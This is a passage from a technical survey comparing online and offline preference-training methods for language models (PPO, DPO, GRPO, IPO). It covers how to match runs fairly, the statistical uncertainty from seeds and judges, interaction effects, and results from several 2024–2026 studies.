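Matching the number of gradient steps is the natural choice when the two runs share a loss, as in Swamy and colleagues' experiment. But it ignores the compute used to generate responses, and it counts a step on new text the same as a step on a pair the model has already seen three times.

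Matching methods on total responses is difficult because researchers must decide which responses count. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could match one reinforcement learning run to SFT on about 10,000, 39,000 or 138,000 examples, depending on whether they counted solvable prompts, correct responses or all responses. The choice affected which method generalized better. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) compared SFT in two ways with ERILS, a reinforcement learning method that mixes another model's responses with the policy's own. When both methods had used the same number of outside responses, ERILS had a peak accuracy of 89.5%, against 83.2% for SFT. When both had taken the same number of steps, SFT improved faster at first and ERILS overtook it later, so a short experiment with matched steps would have favoured SFT.

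**Matching compute** matters to developers with a fixed budget. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about six times as long as SFT. With equal compute, the faster method could use more data, more passes or a wider search for good settings. The result then depends on hardware and software as well as the algorithm, and it provides little evidence about mechanism.

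One way to isolate the algorithm's effect is to compare methods at the same task score. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters and, at a given score on the new task, compared the best retention of old skills that each method achieved. This prevents a method from looking safe merely because it learned little, but it hides any difference in how high a score each method can reach. It can also hide the side effect being studied if that side effect affects the score. For example, a judge that rates flattery highly will give sycophantic models higher win rates, so matching two models on win rate also partly matches them on sycophancy.

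Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, which avoids a problem with comparing methods at the final training step. On-policy and offline methods both improve at first and then get worse as they over-optimize, so a final-step comparison might measure one near its peak and the other well past it.

But matching on KL can remove the effect that the experiment is supposed to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of KL lowers a model's score on older tasks by half a point, whichever method caused the drift. An offline run ends at a KL of 20 and loses 10 points, while an online run ends at 8 and loses 4. The online run loses 6 fewer points, but if the two are compared at a KL of 8, both have lost 4. The online method still causes less forgetting, because it causes less drift. Statisticians call KL a *mediator* in this case, because it lies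 on the path from cause to effect.

Shenfeld and colleagues found something close to this. In a small image-classification network, forgetting followed a single curve as a function of KL for both reinforcement learning and SFT, and the curve explained 96% of the variation. In their language models it explained 71%. Comparing the methods at equal KL would have removed most of the difference in forgetting between them.

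Matching on KL tests whether a method has some effect besides drift. Tang and colleagues found such an effect on response quality, since online training had a higher win rate than offline training at equal KL. To measure the full effect of switching methods, the experimenter should let KL differ and report it. KL values from Tang and colleagues aren't interchangeable with those from Shenfeld and colleagues, because Tang and colleagues average over the trained policy's responses, while Shenfeld and colleagues' formula averages over the original model's.

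Tuning needs the same attention. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline method, but only one configuration for the online method. The offline method still did worse, so unequal tuning can't explain the result. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave 17 algorithms the same compute budget and tried three values for each of three hyperparameters. Even this equal search may have favored some algorithms, because the best models tended to use the smallest learning rate in the grid, and some algorithms might have done better with a smaller one. Their version of DPO also collects new preferences as it trains, so its ranking doesn't apply to offline DPO.

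### Is the difference real?

Suppose that after DPO a model gives way to the user on 12% of 1,000 questions, and after PPO on 15% of 1,000. The difference is 3 points. Its standard error, treating the two sets of answers as independent, is

√( 0.12 × 0.88 / 1000 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 1000 ) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 6 points, so the result is on the border of statistical significance.

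This measures only the variation from the choice of test questions. Training results also vary by chance, because a different random seed changes the order of the data and, in online methods, the sampled responses. Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, changing only the seed, and the two runs scored 16.45% and 12.43% on grade-school mathematics. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between DPO runs was 0.6 points in one set of experiments and 2.3 in another.

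If sycophancy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points for each method, the 3-point difference between one run of each would have a standard error of √(1.5² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.2 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Even with unlimited test questions, the standard error would still be 2.8 points, and only more training runs would reduce it further.

If both models answer the same questions, one can at least reduce the other source of error. Say that both give way on the same 100 questions, the DPO model alone on another 20, and the PPO model alone on another 50. The rates are still 12% and 15%, but the 100 shared questions no longer contribute to the uncertainty about the difference:

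√( 20 + 50 − 30² / 1000 ) / 1000 ≈ 0.008

With this paired comparison and five seeds per method, the standard error comes to about 1.5 points again, this time with seed variation included.

Several answers to the same question can provide less evidence than the same number of answers to different questions. Blank and colleagues collect 11,000 answers by challenging the model's answer to each of 1,000 questions with 11 different prompts, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". If the answers were independent, the standard error in the example would fall from 1.5 points to 0.5. But a model that is unsure of an answer will probably give way to several of the challenges, so the true standard error is between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

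An unreliable judge can also hide a real difference between models. Spangher and colleagues compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts, using a judge they found to be 70% accurate. If the judge's mistakes are random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54%. The standard error on 200 prompts is about 3.5 points, so the comparison would often fail to distinguish a true 60% win rate from an even split.

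The more comparisons an experimenter makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the original. At the usual 5% threshold, 19 independent comparisons with no real differences would produce at least one false positive 62% of the time. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. A variant called ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 was well above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Five seeds were too few to establish a difference among so many candidates, so the result doesn't show that ORPO and DPO are equal. The same caution applies to a search for side effects that tests sycophancy, refusal, persona and twenty other behaviours.

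### Changing two factors together

Changing one factor at a time can mislead when the effect of one depends on another. A two-by-two design trains all four combinations. Here are *invented* sycophancy rates for two response sources and two losses:

| Invented rates | DPO loss | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed dataset** | 20% | 14% |
| **Fresh samples** | 13% | 12% |

The same reward model would have to label the responses in all four cells, or the rows would differ in their labels too.

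Offline DPO and online GRPO, the two methods people would ordinarily compare, differ by 8 points in sycophancy. Fresh samples reduce sycophancy by 7 points with the DPO loss but by only 2 with the GRPO loss. Switching from the DPO loss to the GRPO loss reduces it by 6 points on the fixed dataset but by only 1 on fresh samples. Either change alone achieves most of the reduction, and the second adds little. This dependence of each effect on the other change is an *interaction*, and its size is the difference between the two effects of fresh samples, 7 − 2 = 5 points.

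An experimenter who ran only offline DPO, online DPO and online GRPO would attribute 7 points to sampling and 1 to the loss. Someone who ran offline GRPO instead of online DPO would attribute 2 points to sampling and 6 to the loss. Both would have measured correctly, but with an interaction this large, there is no single correct way to divide the 8 points between sampling and the loss.

Interactions are hard to measure precisely because all four cells contribute noise. If each rate has a standard error of 1.5 points, the interaction has a standard error of 3 points, and the 5-point interaction above would not be statistically significant. Halving the interaction's standard error would take about four times as many runs, and more questions as well.

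Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found that whether on-policy data helps in teacher-student distillation depends on the loss. They varied which model wrote the responses, the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence in the loss, with three seeds for each combination. *Forward* KL averages over the teacher's token probabilities and *reverse* KL over the student's. With forward KL, average accuracy was between 71% and 73% whichever model wrote the responses. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%, depending partly on the learning rate, and student-written (on-policy) responses worked better.

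The learning rate had the largest effect on forgetting. At the lower rate, scores on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, while at the higher rate they fell by 11 to 14. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses made much less difference. If the on-policy runs had used the lower rate and the off-policy runs the higher one, on-policy data would have appeared to prevent forgetting. These experiments didn't use preference data, but the same mistake is easy to make when comparing PPO and DPO, because people usually train them at different learning rates.

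Li makes a comparison like the 8-point one in the invented table. Li estimates that online training adds about 9 points over offline training on grade-school mathematics, where GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. But those runs differed in their loss and KL penalty as well as in the source of their responses, so the 9 points are the combined effect of all three differences.

Li also tried to explain why SimPO was the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model was the only one in the main comparison trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, so Li concluded that model size was responsible. That is plausible, but Li lacked the hardware to train all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model, so the experiments don't rule out that LoRA matters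 only in larger models.

### A checklist of failures

- **The seeds don't work.** Repeated runs agree to the last decimal. Li's DPO runs scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds, because a software default gave all of them the same data order.
- **There are too few runs.** The ranking changes when someone repeats the experiment, or the gap between methods is no larger than the gap between two seeds of one method.
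- **One method had worse tuning.** Its best setting lies at the edge of the search grid, or its score is still rising when training stops.
- **The KL penalty does nothing.** Changing β leaves the measured KL where it was.
- **The labels differ.** The gap shrinks when the same model labels both the recorded and the fresh responses.
- **The match removed the effect.** The methods differ at the end of training or at equal task scores, but not at equal KL.
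- **The score measures formatting.** A strict and a lenient grader disagree. Li's untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with a strict grader and 62.9% with one that accepted answers in any format.
- **The name is wrong.** A method called DPO needs a reward model or a judge during training, which means that it is online.

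## PPO against DPO on the same preference data

Developers usually choose between PPO and DPO as complete methods, with all their differences. Two studies from 2024 compared them this way, and both found that PPO did better. The studies used Llama 2, Code Llama and early Llama 3 models, so their numbers are out of date, but few later experiments have compared the two methods under such closely matched conditions.

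### Dialogue and competitive programming

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why the leading chatbots used PPO when DPO models topped many academic benchmarks. They first trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. On a reward model not used in training, the SFT model averaged 0.532, the DPO model 0.611 and the PPO model 0.718.

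They also tried iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that collects fresh pairs in rounds and uses the latest DPO model as the reference for the next round. It scored 0.678, closing about three-fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO.

PPO trains against one reward model, so a second reward model with similar biases may overrate PPO's outputs. Direct comparisons gave weaker evidence. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, and rated the rest as ties. If each method were equally likely to be preferred, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO by 45% to 29%, but they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time.

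The gap was far larger in programming. APPS and CodeContests are collections of competition problems with test cases, so PPO could use the test results as its reward. On CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests. With Code Llama 34B, the SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. After one epoch on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, the DPO model was writing meaningless snippets, which likelihood displacement could explain.

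However, PPO and DPO learned from different data in this comparison. PPO received a new test result for every program it wrote, which gave it information that a fixed set of pairs doesn't contain. Iterative DPO is a fairer comparison on APPS, because the same tests labelled its samples. It still did worse than SFT at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, while PPO roughly matched SFT at 7 billion and beat it at the two larger sizes.

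### The settings that PPO needed

Xu and colleagues got these results only after making three changes to a standard PPO setup. They normalized the advantages within each batch, raised the batch size from 64 to 512, and slowly updated the reference model using a moving average of the policy's weights. The table shows the results as these changes are added one at a time. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems that at least one of five programs solved, and the CodeContests column gives the share of problems that at least one of 1,000 programs solved.

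| | Dialogue reward | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Standard PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

In dialogue, standard PPO already beat DPO. On APPS, standard PPO did much worse than iterative DPO, which solved 34.2%, so a team that used only the standard settings would have reported the opposite result. The moving reference also changes the KL penalty, since it lets the policy drift further from the SFT model at the same β, and ordinary DPO had no moving reference.

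Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less thoroughly than PPO. They varied its batch size and tried β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, but kept the learning rate at one value. They trained DPO for one or two epochs and PPO for 5 to 16, and picked the best PPO checkpoint on validation data. More epochs might not have helped DPO on code, where its performance was already getting worse. But a smaller β might have helped in dialogue, since the other 2024 study got its best DPO results with β at 0.01.

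DPO depended much more than PPO on a starting model that already resembled the training data, and this difference is harder to attribute to tuning. When the reference model for APPS was the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Code Llama instead of its SFT version, DPO's average success rate fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

### Five datasets with both methods tuned

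Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a closer comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They initialized both the policy and the reward model from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2. Both methods used the same labelled pairs and prompts. In pilot runs, the team tuned the two methods about as evenly as any study in this literature, trying three learning rates and three values of β for DPO, and four values of β, several batch sizes and up to three epochs for PPO.

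The overall score averages six categories drawn from 11 benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8 overall, 47.8 in reasoning and 45.1 in coding. Each cell gives DPO's score first and PPO's second:

| Preference data | Overall | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web answers) | 56.7 / 57.3 | 47.8 / 47.8 | 42.4 / 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' choices) | 54.7 / 55.9 | 50.2 / 49.2 | 45.9 / 46.4 |
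| HH-RLHF (human comparisons) | 57.8 / 57.9 | 47.6 / 48.6 | 44.2 / 45.9 |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 58.4 / 58.7 | 45.8 / 51.2 | 39.0 / 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 61.0 / 62.2 | 50.9 / 52.0 | 45.9 / 47.7 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the noise that retraining might introduce. Elsewhere in the paper, a PPO run on UltraFeedback with the same settings scores 61.7 instead of 62.2.

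PPO's advantage over DPO was concentrated in coding, at 2.9 points, and reasoning, at 1.3. Instruction following and factual knowledge hardly differed. The differences in safety and truthfulness went in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. On average, DPO lowered the SFT model's coding score by 1.6 points and PPO raised it by 1.3, so more than half of the coding gap came from DPO making the model worse. The reasoning gap came almost entirely from Nectar, shrinking to 0.3 points when that dataset is excluded.

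Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning step by step on math problems, even without examples of this in the prompt. So part of the reasoning gain may come from PPO reinforcing the habit of writing out steps, rather than from better reasoning at each step.

### Larger reward models and extra prompts

Unlike DPO, PPO can use a reward model larger than the policy and train on prompts that nobody has labelled. Either option would make a comparison with DPO less even, so Ivison and colleagues tested them separately.

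In one PPO experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the 13-billion-parameter one, trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The larger model was clearly better at picking good answers. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers from the SFT model raised the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. But the policy trained with PPO improved little. Its overall score rose from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that gain came from grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

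Training the smaller reward model on more data was even less useful. Its score on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the overall score of the PPO model trained against it fell to 61.6.

Extra prompts helped when they closely matched the test. PPO reached 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the SFT model, when it used prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, prompts from outside UltraFeedback made the result worse, probably because the reward model's scores were unreliable on those prompts. Mixing mathematics and coding prompts into UltraFeedback did not improve the overall score with any of the four reward models.

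PPO's advantage in the main comparison therefore didn't depend on extra prompts or a bigger reward model. It could still come from the fresh samples, the form of the loss, how the KL penalty works or some combination of these, because all three differed between the runs.

### The size of the data effect

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, summarizes these experiments as showing an 8% improvement from better data and a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO. But the 8 points are the largest gain in instruction following and truthfulness over a model with no preference training, while the 2.5 points are PPO's largest lead over DPO in mathematics.

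A fairer comparison uses the overall scores in the table. Under DPO, two of the five datasets picked at random differ by 2.9 points on average, about four times PPO's average lead of 0.7 over DPO. The best and worst datasets differ by 6.3 points under either method, although Chatbot Arena's low score is mostly due to safety.

Even small changes to the labels could matter as much as the algorithm. UltraFeedback gives each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the pairs by the average of the separate scores, instead of by the overall score, raised the DPO model from 60.3 to 61.0, which matches the 0.7-point gap between PPO and DPO.

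The number of pairs mattered less than one might expect. DPO scored 58.0 when trained on 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer, a human-annotated dataset with separate scores for each quality, and almost the same when trained on all 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

There are few matched comparisons on newer models, partly because many developers moved from PPO to GRPO. The most useful one is a by-product of *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a Chinese preference dataset and tested it against two existing ones, using both DPO and PPO. The experiments used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, each trained from two different SFT versions. This gives 30 pairs of DPO and PPO runs that share a starting model and a dataset.

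Averaged over all 30, the two methods score nearly the same on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark with a ten-point scale. DPO averages 5.44 and PPO 5.32 with GPT-4o as the judge, and 5.08 and 5.10 with DeepSeek-V3. PPO has no advantage on the reasoning half of the benchmark either. Moving from the weakest dataset to the strongest adds about 0.5 points with the first judge and 0.2 to 0.3 with the second, so the data again mattered more than the algorithm, though the strongest dataset was also more than ten times as large as either of the others.

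The averages hide large differences between individual runs. GPT-4o scored PPO 0.56 points above DPO in one pairing and 0.89 points below it in another. Jin and colleagues set out to compare datasets, and AlignBench doesn't test whether code runs, so their results don't contradict the coding gains from 2024. But the results do cast doubt on whether PPO has a general advantage.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, looked inside the training runs. They measured how steadily each method moves towards the answers that the finished model will give. First they trained a model to the end and recorded its answers to a set of new questions. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and computed

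G = ∇L_final · ∇L_train

where L_final is the negative log-likelihood of those recorded answers and L_train is the loss of PPO or DPO. If G is positive, a small training step makes the final answers more likely. If it is near zero or negative, the step leads somewhere else.

On Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, G stayed clearly positive under DPO but close to zero and slightly negative under PPO. Qwen3 1.7B showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO behaves like supervised learning with a stable target, while PPO keeps exploring and its target moves.

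During DPO training, the two parts of the loss switched roles. At first, raising the probability of the chosen responses moved the Pythia model towards its final answers, and lowering the probability of the rejected ones held it back. From about step 3,500, lowering the rejected responses also moved the model towards those answers, and after about step 5,500, raising the chosen responses held it back. The switch disappeared when the questions came from the training set, which suggests that the model had begun to overfit the chosen responses.

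This steadiness is only limited evidence in favor of DPO. Wang and colleagues left out batches with unusually large gradients to approximate the gradient clipping that developers normally use, and including those batches changed DPO's pattern noticeably. A steady direction also isn't necessarily a good one, since performance fell or training became unstable when they removed parts of either loss that had a negative G.

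They also report win rates against the SFT model, averaged over five seeds, and these strongly favour DPO:

| | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 72.1% | 67.7% |
| PPO | 56.0% | 57.1% | 55.6% |

DPO learned from the UltraFeedback pairs, while PPO used ready-made reward models that other teams had trained, so the two methods did not learn from the same preferences. PPO also trained on responses of at most 256 or 400 tokens, while the test allowed 512. Running several seeds makes the gap reliable for these setups, but it can't remove the effect of differences that are present in every run. Changing the balance between the two halves of the DPO loss during training raised Qwen3's win rate to 87.9%, so adjusting a single method can produce a gap of 15 points.

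The 9-point lead that Li found for GRPO over DPO on GSM8K depended on the test and the model size. The same two 1.5-billion-parameter models were within 0.1 points of each other on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, and DPO led by 1.5 points on GSM8K at 0.5 billion parameters. The choice of online loss mattered more than the choice between online and offline training. At 1.5 billion parameters, two online losses related to GRPO scored only 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K, well below DPO.

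### The case for DPO and the reply

DPO's clearest advantage is speed. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, a DPO run on UltraFeedback took 9 hours, while PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. They could cut a 60-hour PPO run to 12 hours by generating responses in larger batches, but this made the samples slightly stale, and the overall score fell by 0.6 points, nearly all of PPO's average lead over DPO.

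A team can use the time it saves with DPO to choose better preference pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected pairs by the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, and DPO did at least as well on the selected subset as on the full dataset. Less can also go wrong with DPO. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the team behind Bielik, a Polish language model, trained a Polish reward model and tried PPO with it, but saw no improvement over DPO. The result of this one attempt may have been due more to the reward model or the settings than to PPO itself, but a team that uses DPO doesn't have to get either of them right.

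*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives the usual advice to choose DPO when the preference pairs are varied and of high quality. It recommends PPO, at 4 to 8 times the training cost, when the pairs cover too little or the model has to go beyond them. The evidence for choosing DPO on varied, high-quality pairs is mixed. In Jin and colleagues' runs, DPO and PPO tied on the best dataset. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, was as large as on any other.

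Those who favour PPO can reply that it needs extra resources only during training, while users get the better model for as long as it is in service. They can also point out that a matched comparison keeps PPO from learning from rewards and prompts outside the preference pairs, which is what it does best. Ivison and colleagues recommend PPO with a large reward model for this reason. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1 overall, PPO with a reward model of the same size scored 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 65.8. But when they added the mixed mathematics and coding prompts to the last of these runs, the score dropped to 58.9, below the 61.3 of the SFT model they had started from.

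## Changing only where the responses come from

Comparing PPO with DPO can't show whether fresh samples matter, because the two methods also differ in their loss and KL penalty. Several teams have therefore kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the responses. In most of their experiments, a policy learned more from its own recent responses than from a fixed dataset. But the benefit nearly disappeared on some tasks, and some models did better with responses that other models wrote.

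### An experiment with a simulated annotator

An online run needs labels for responses that no annotator has seen. To simulate the annotator, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons and treated its judgments as the truth. The offline run trained directly on pairs that the golden model had relabelled. For the online run, they trained a 770-million-parameter proxy on the same pairs and used it to label the new responses. The policies were T5 language models, also with 770 million parameters in most experiments.

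Both runs used the IPO loss:

L = ( β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) − 1/2 )²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is exactly 1/(2β), which is 5 at the usual β of 0.1. The goldfish pair had a gap of 5 once the policy gave both poems a log-probability of −58. IPO would stop there with a loss of zero, while DPO still had a loss of 0.474 and would keep pushing the poems apart. IPO has the same blind spot as DPO, because its loss would also be zero if both poems had fallen to −62. (The formula above comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the target gap as β/2, which doesn't fit its own description of a larger β as stronger regularization.)

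Tang and colleagues used four datasets: summaries of forum posts, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and Chat Arena, a set of side-by-side comparisons of chatbots. They plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model. To compute win rates, they used the golden model to compare each checkpoint's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the golden model's labels. All the prompts came from the training data, so the results measure how well each method learned its task but not how it would do on new prompts.

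The online run reached a higher peak win rate on every dataset before over-optimization set in. Its lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on Chat Arena and harmlessness.

The offline run started with fairly favourable data. The SFT stage had trained the policy on both responses from every pair, so the recorded responses resembled the policy's own outputs. The mismatch grew later as the policy changed, because the dataset stayed fixed.

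### Five possible explanations

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap came from the variety of the online data, the quality of the recorded responses, the policy's accuracy at telling better responses from worse ones, the contrastive form of the loss, or the small size of the policy.

To test variety, they saved every pair the online run had generated, along with the proxy's label, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order should reproduce the online run exactly, since the starting point and batches are the same. In practice, the training statistics agreed to within about 0.1% for most of the run, although missing even one or two batches made the runs diverge. They then shuffled the pairs, so that the new policy trained on the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, but in a different order.

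On the summary, helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, training on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than ordinary offline training. It came close to the online run only on Chat Arena. The variety of the data therefore can't be the main reason the online run did better on the other three datasets, and it must matter when the policy is trained on each response.

A likely reason is that the online run always compares two responses that the policy might currently write. The shuffled run may start with two responses from the end of the online run, which the policy would almost never write at that stage. Training can lower a contrastive loss on such a pair without much changing the responses that the policy does write. But shuffling also removes the gradual progression from weak responses to strong ones, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of on-policy data from that of this ordering.

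Many recorded responses are mediocre, but replacing them with better ones did not bring offline training up to the level of online training. Tang and colleagues generated both responses to each prompt with the final online policy and labelled them with the golden model. Offline training on these strong pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model, and the resulting policy was much worse than the one that generated the data. In theory, IPO's optimal policy should improve on the policy that generated the data, but the theory assumes that every possible response has some probability of appearing in the dataset.

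A dataset that paired SFT responses with responses from step 800 of the online run worked better than one that paired step 800 with step 4,000. It helped to have at least one response from the model at the start of training, which makes the data closer to on-policy for the first part of the run. Widening the difference in quality between the two responses did little by itself.

The offline policies were better than the online ones at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. The offline policies gave the preferred response the higher log-ratio in 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs, while the online policies did so in slightly less than half. Among the offline checkpoints, this accuracy was almost unrelated to win rate. All the runs made the preferred responses in the recorded pairs less likely, and the offline run reduced their likelihood the most.

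To test whether the form of the loss mattered, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with *Best-of-2*, which is SFT on the preferred response of each pair. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chat Arena. Unlike with IPO, however, training on the shuffled pairs matched the online run, so the order of the data seems to matter mainly for contrastive losses. SFT makes a good response more likely at whatever point in training it appears, while a contrastive loss changes only its probability relative to another response.

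The gap between offline and online training was somewhat smaller for policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between shuffled and online training shrank much more on two of the three tasks in this comparison. Even the largest of these policies is small by current standards, so the order of the data may matter less in a modern model than the main experiment suggests.

### Fresh samples or a better judge?

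Swamy and colleagues also kept the loss fixed, using DPO for both the online and offline runs. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, with three seeds per method. GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 prompts. The online run's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline run's, and this lead stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the preference data.

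Their online run was much less online than Tang and colleagues', because the policy generated all 25 responses to each prompt before training began. A reward model then picked the best and worst as a pair. Strictly speaking, this is offline DPO on on-policy data. A single batch of samples was enough for a large gain, though part of the gain may have come from better pairs, since the best of 25 responses is likely to be stronger than the better of two.

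A reward model might also have an advantage because it makes better use of varied data. The original pairs came from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with a narrow dataset in which the SFT model wrote every response and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO from the SFT model then did about as well as offline DPO, which is unsurprising because both runs trained on the SFT model's samples and differed mainly in whether the reward model or GPT-4o labelled them. But when they continued training from the offline DPO policy, using new samples from that policy, the win rate rose again. The reward model was trained only on the narrow data, so it didn't need varied data to be useful.

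Another round of this kind also did better than a second epoch of offline DPO on the original pairs, so additional training doesn't explain the improvement.

When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. They take this as evidence that judging a summary is easier than writing one, as their generation-verification hypothesis requires.

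Tang and colleagues attributed the gain to the on-policy samples themselves, mostly because their other explanations had failed. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the samples help, since the reward model's labels contain no new human judgments. Extra prompts didn't help in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, which is evidence against the idea that redundant examples help by making the optimization easier.

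On-policy samples added only about 1 point on two-word summaries and nothing with the reward based on a reference summary, which suggests that they are not useful in themselves. Another epoch of offline DPO slightly raised the policy's score on the reference-based reward, so the policy still had room to improve there.

The shuffled pairs count against Swamy and colleagues' view, because the proxy had labelled all of them. Any simple rule it had learned was therefore already in the data, yet the policy still fell short on three of the four datasets. Adding prompts tests whether more samples help, whereas shuffling tests whether keeping them up to date helps. Both teams could be partly right. The reward model may supply a rule that is easy to learn, and fresh samples may reveal where the policy's current responses violate that rule.

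### When good responses are rare

By early 2024, some studies had found reinforcement learning important for preference training, while others had found DPO or even SFT sufficient. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the result depends on how often the starting model already writes good responses. If good responses are rare, the policy has to change a lot, and fresh samples should help. If they are common, old samples should be enough.

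They tested this with artificial preferences about length:

- **Min Length:** shorter responses are always better, so the best ones are far from what the starting model usually writes.
- **Mode Length:** the best responses have the dataset's average length, which the starting model often produces.
- **Skew Length:** shorter is better again, but most of the recorded responses are much shorter than the starting model's own.

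In each case they trained a reward model on the pairs and then ran PPO against it. Every update used 64 responses, but the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time, so when it generated more than 64, some updates used slightly stale samples. In Min Length, the policy learned to write short responses sooner when the samples were fresher. The differences in reward were larger in Skew Length, and in Mode Length freshness made almost no difference. Fresher samples also helped two other online algorithms on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human preferences, where the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

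Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples and a loss that pushes down bad responses each helped, and that combining them, as online DPO does, helped more. Their models were small and many of their rewards were artificial, so the later experiments are better evidence of the effect's size. Still, the contrast between Min Length and Mode Length may explain why the benefit varies so much between tasks. Annotators tend to prefer longer responses than people usually write, so Tajwar and colleagues expect ordinary preference training to resemble Min Length more than Mode Length.

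Their explanation relies on the reward model being roughly right about responses that are rare in its training data. Swamy and colleagues doubt this, because over-optimization shows that reward models often fail on unfamiliar responses. They also see no obvious reason why a reward model should generalize better than a policy trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs.

### From offline to online in steps

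Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online DPO, which differ in how often the model that generates the responses is updated to the current weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary user requests, where an existing reward model scored the responses.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics tests, and GPT-4o's ratings on two benchmarks of general helpfulness. AlpacaEval is a win rate corrected for response length, and s is the number of updates between refreshes of the weights. (The paper's main table of these ratings has two column headings swapped, as a comparison with its later table shows.)

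| | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
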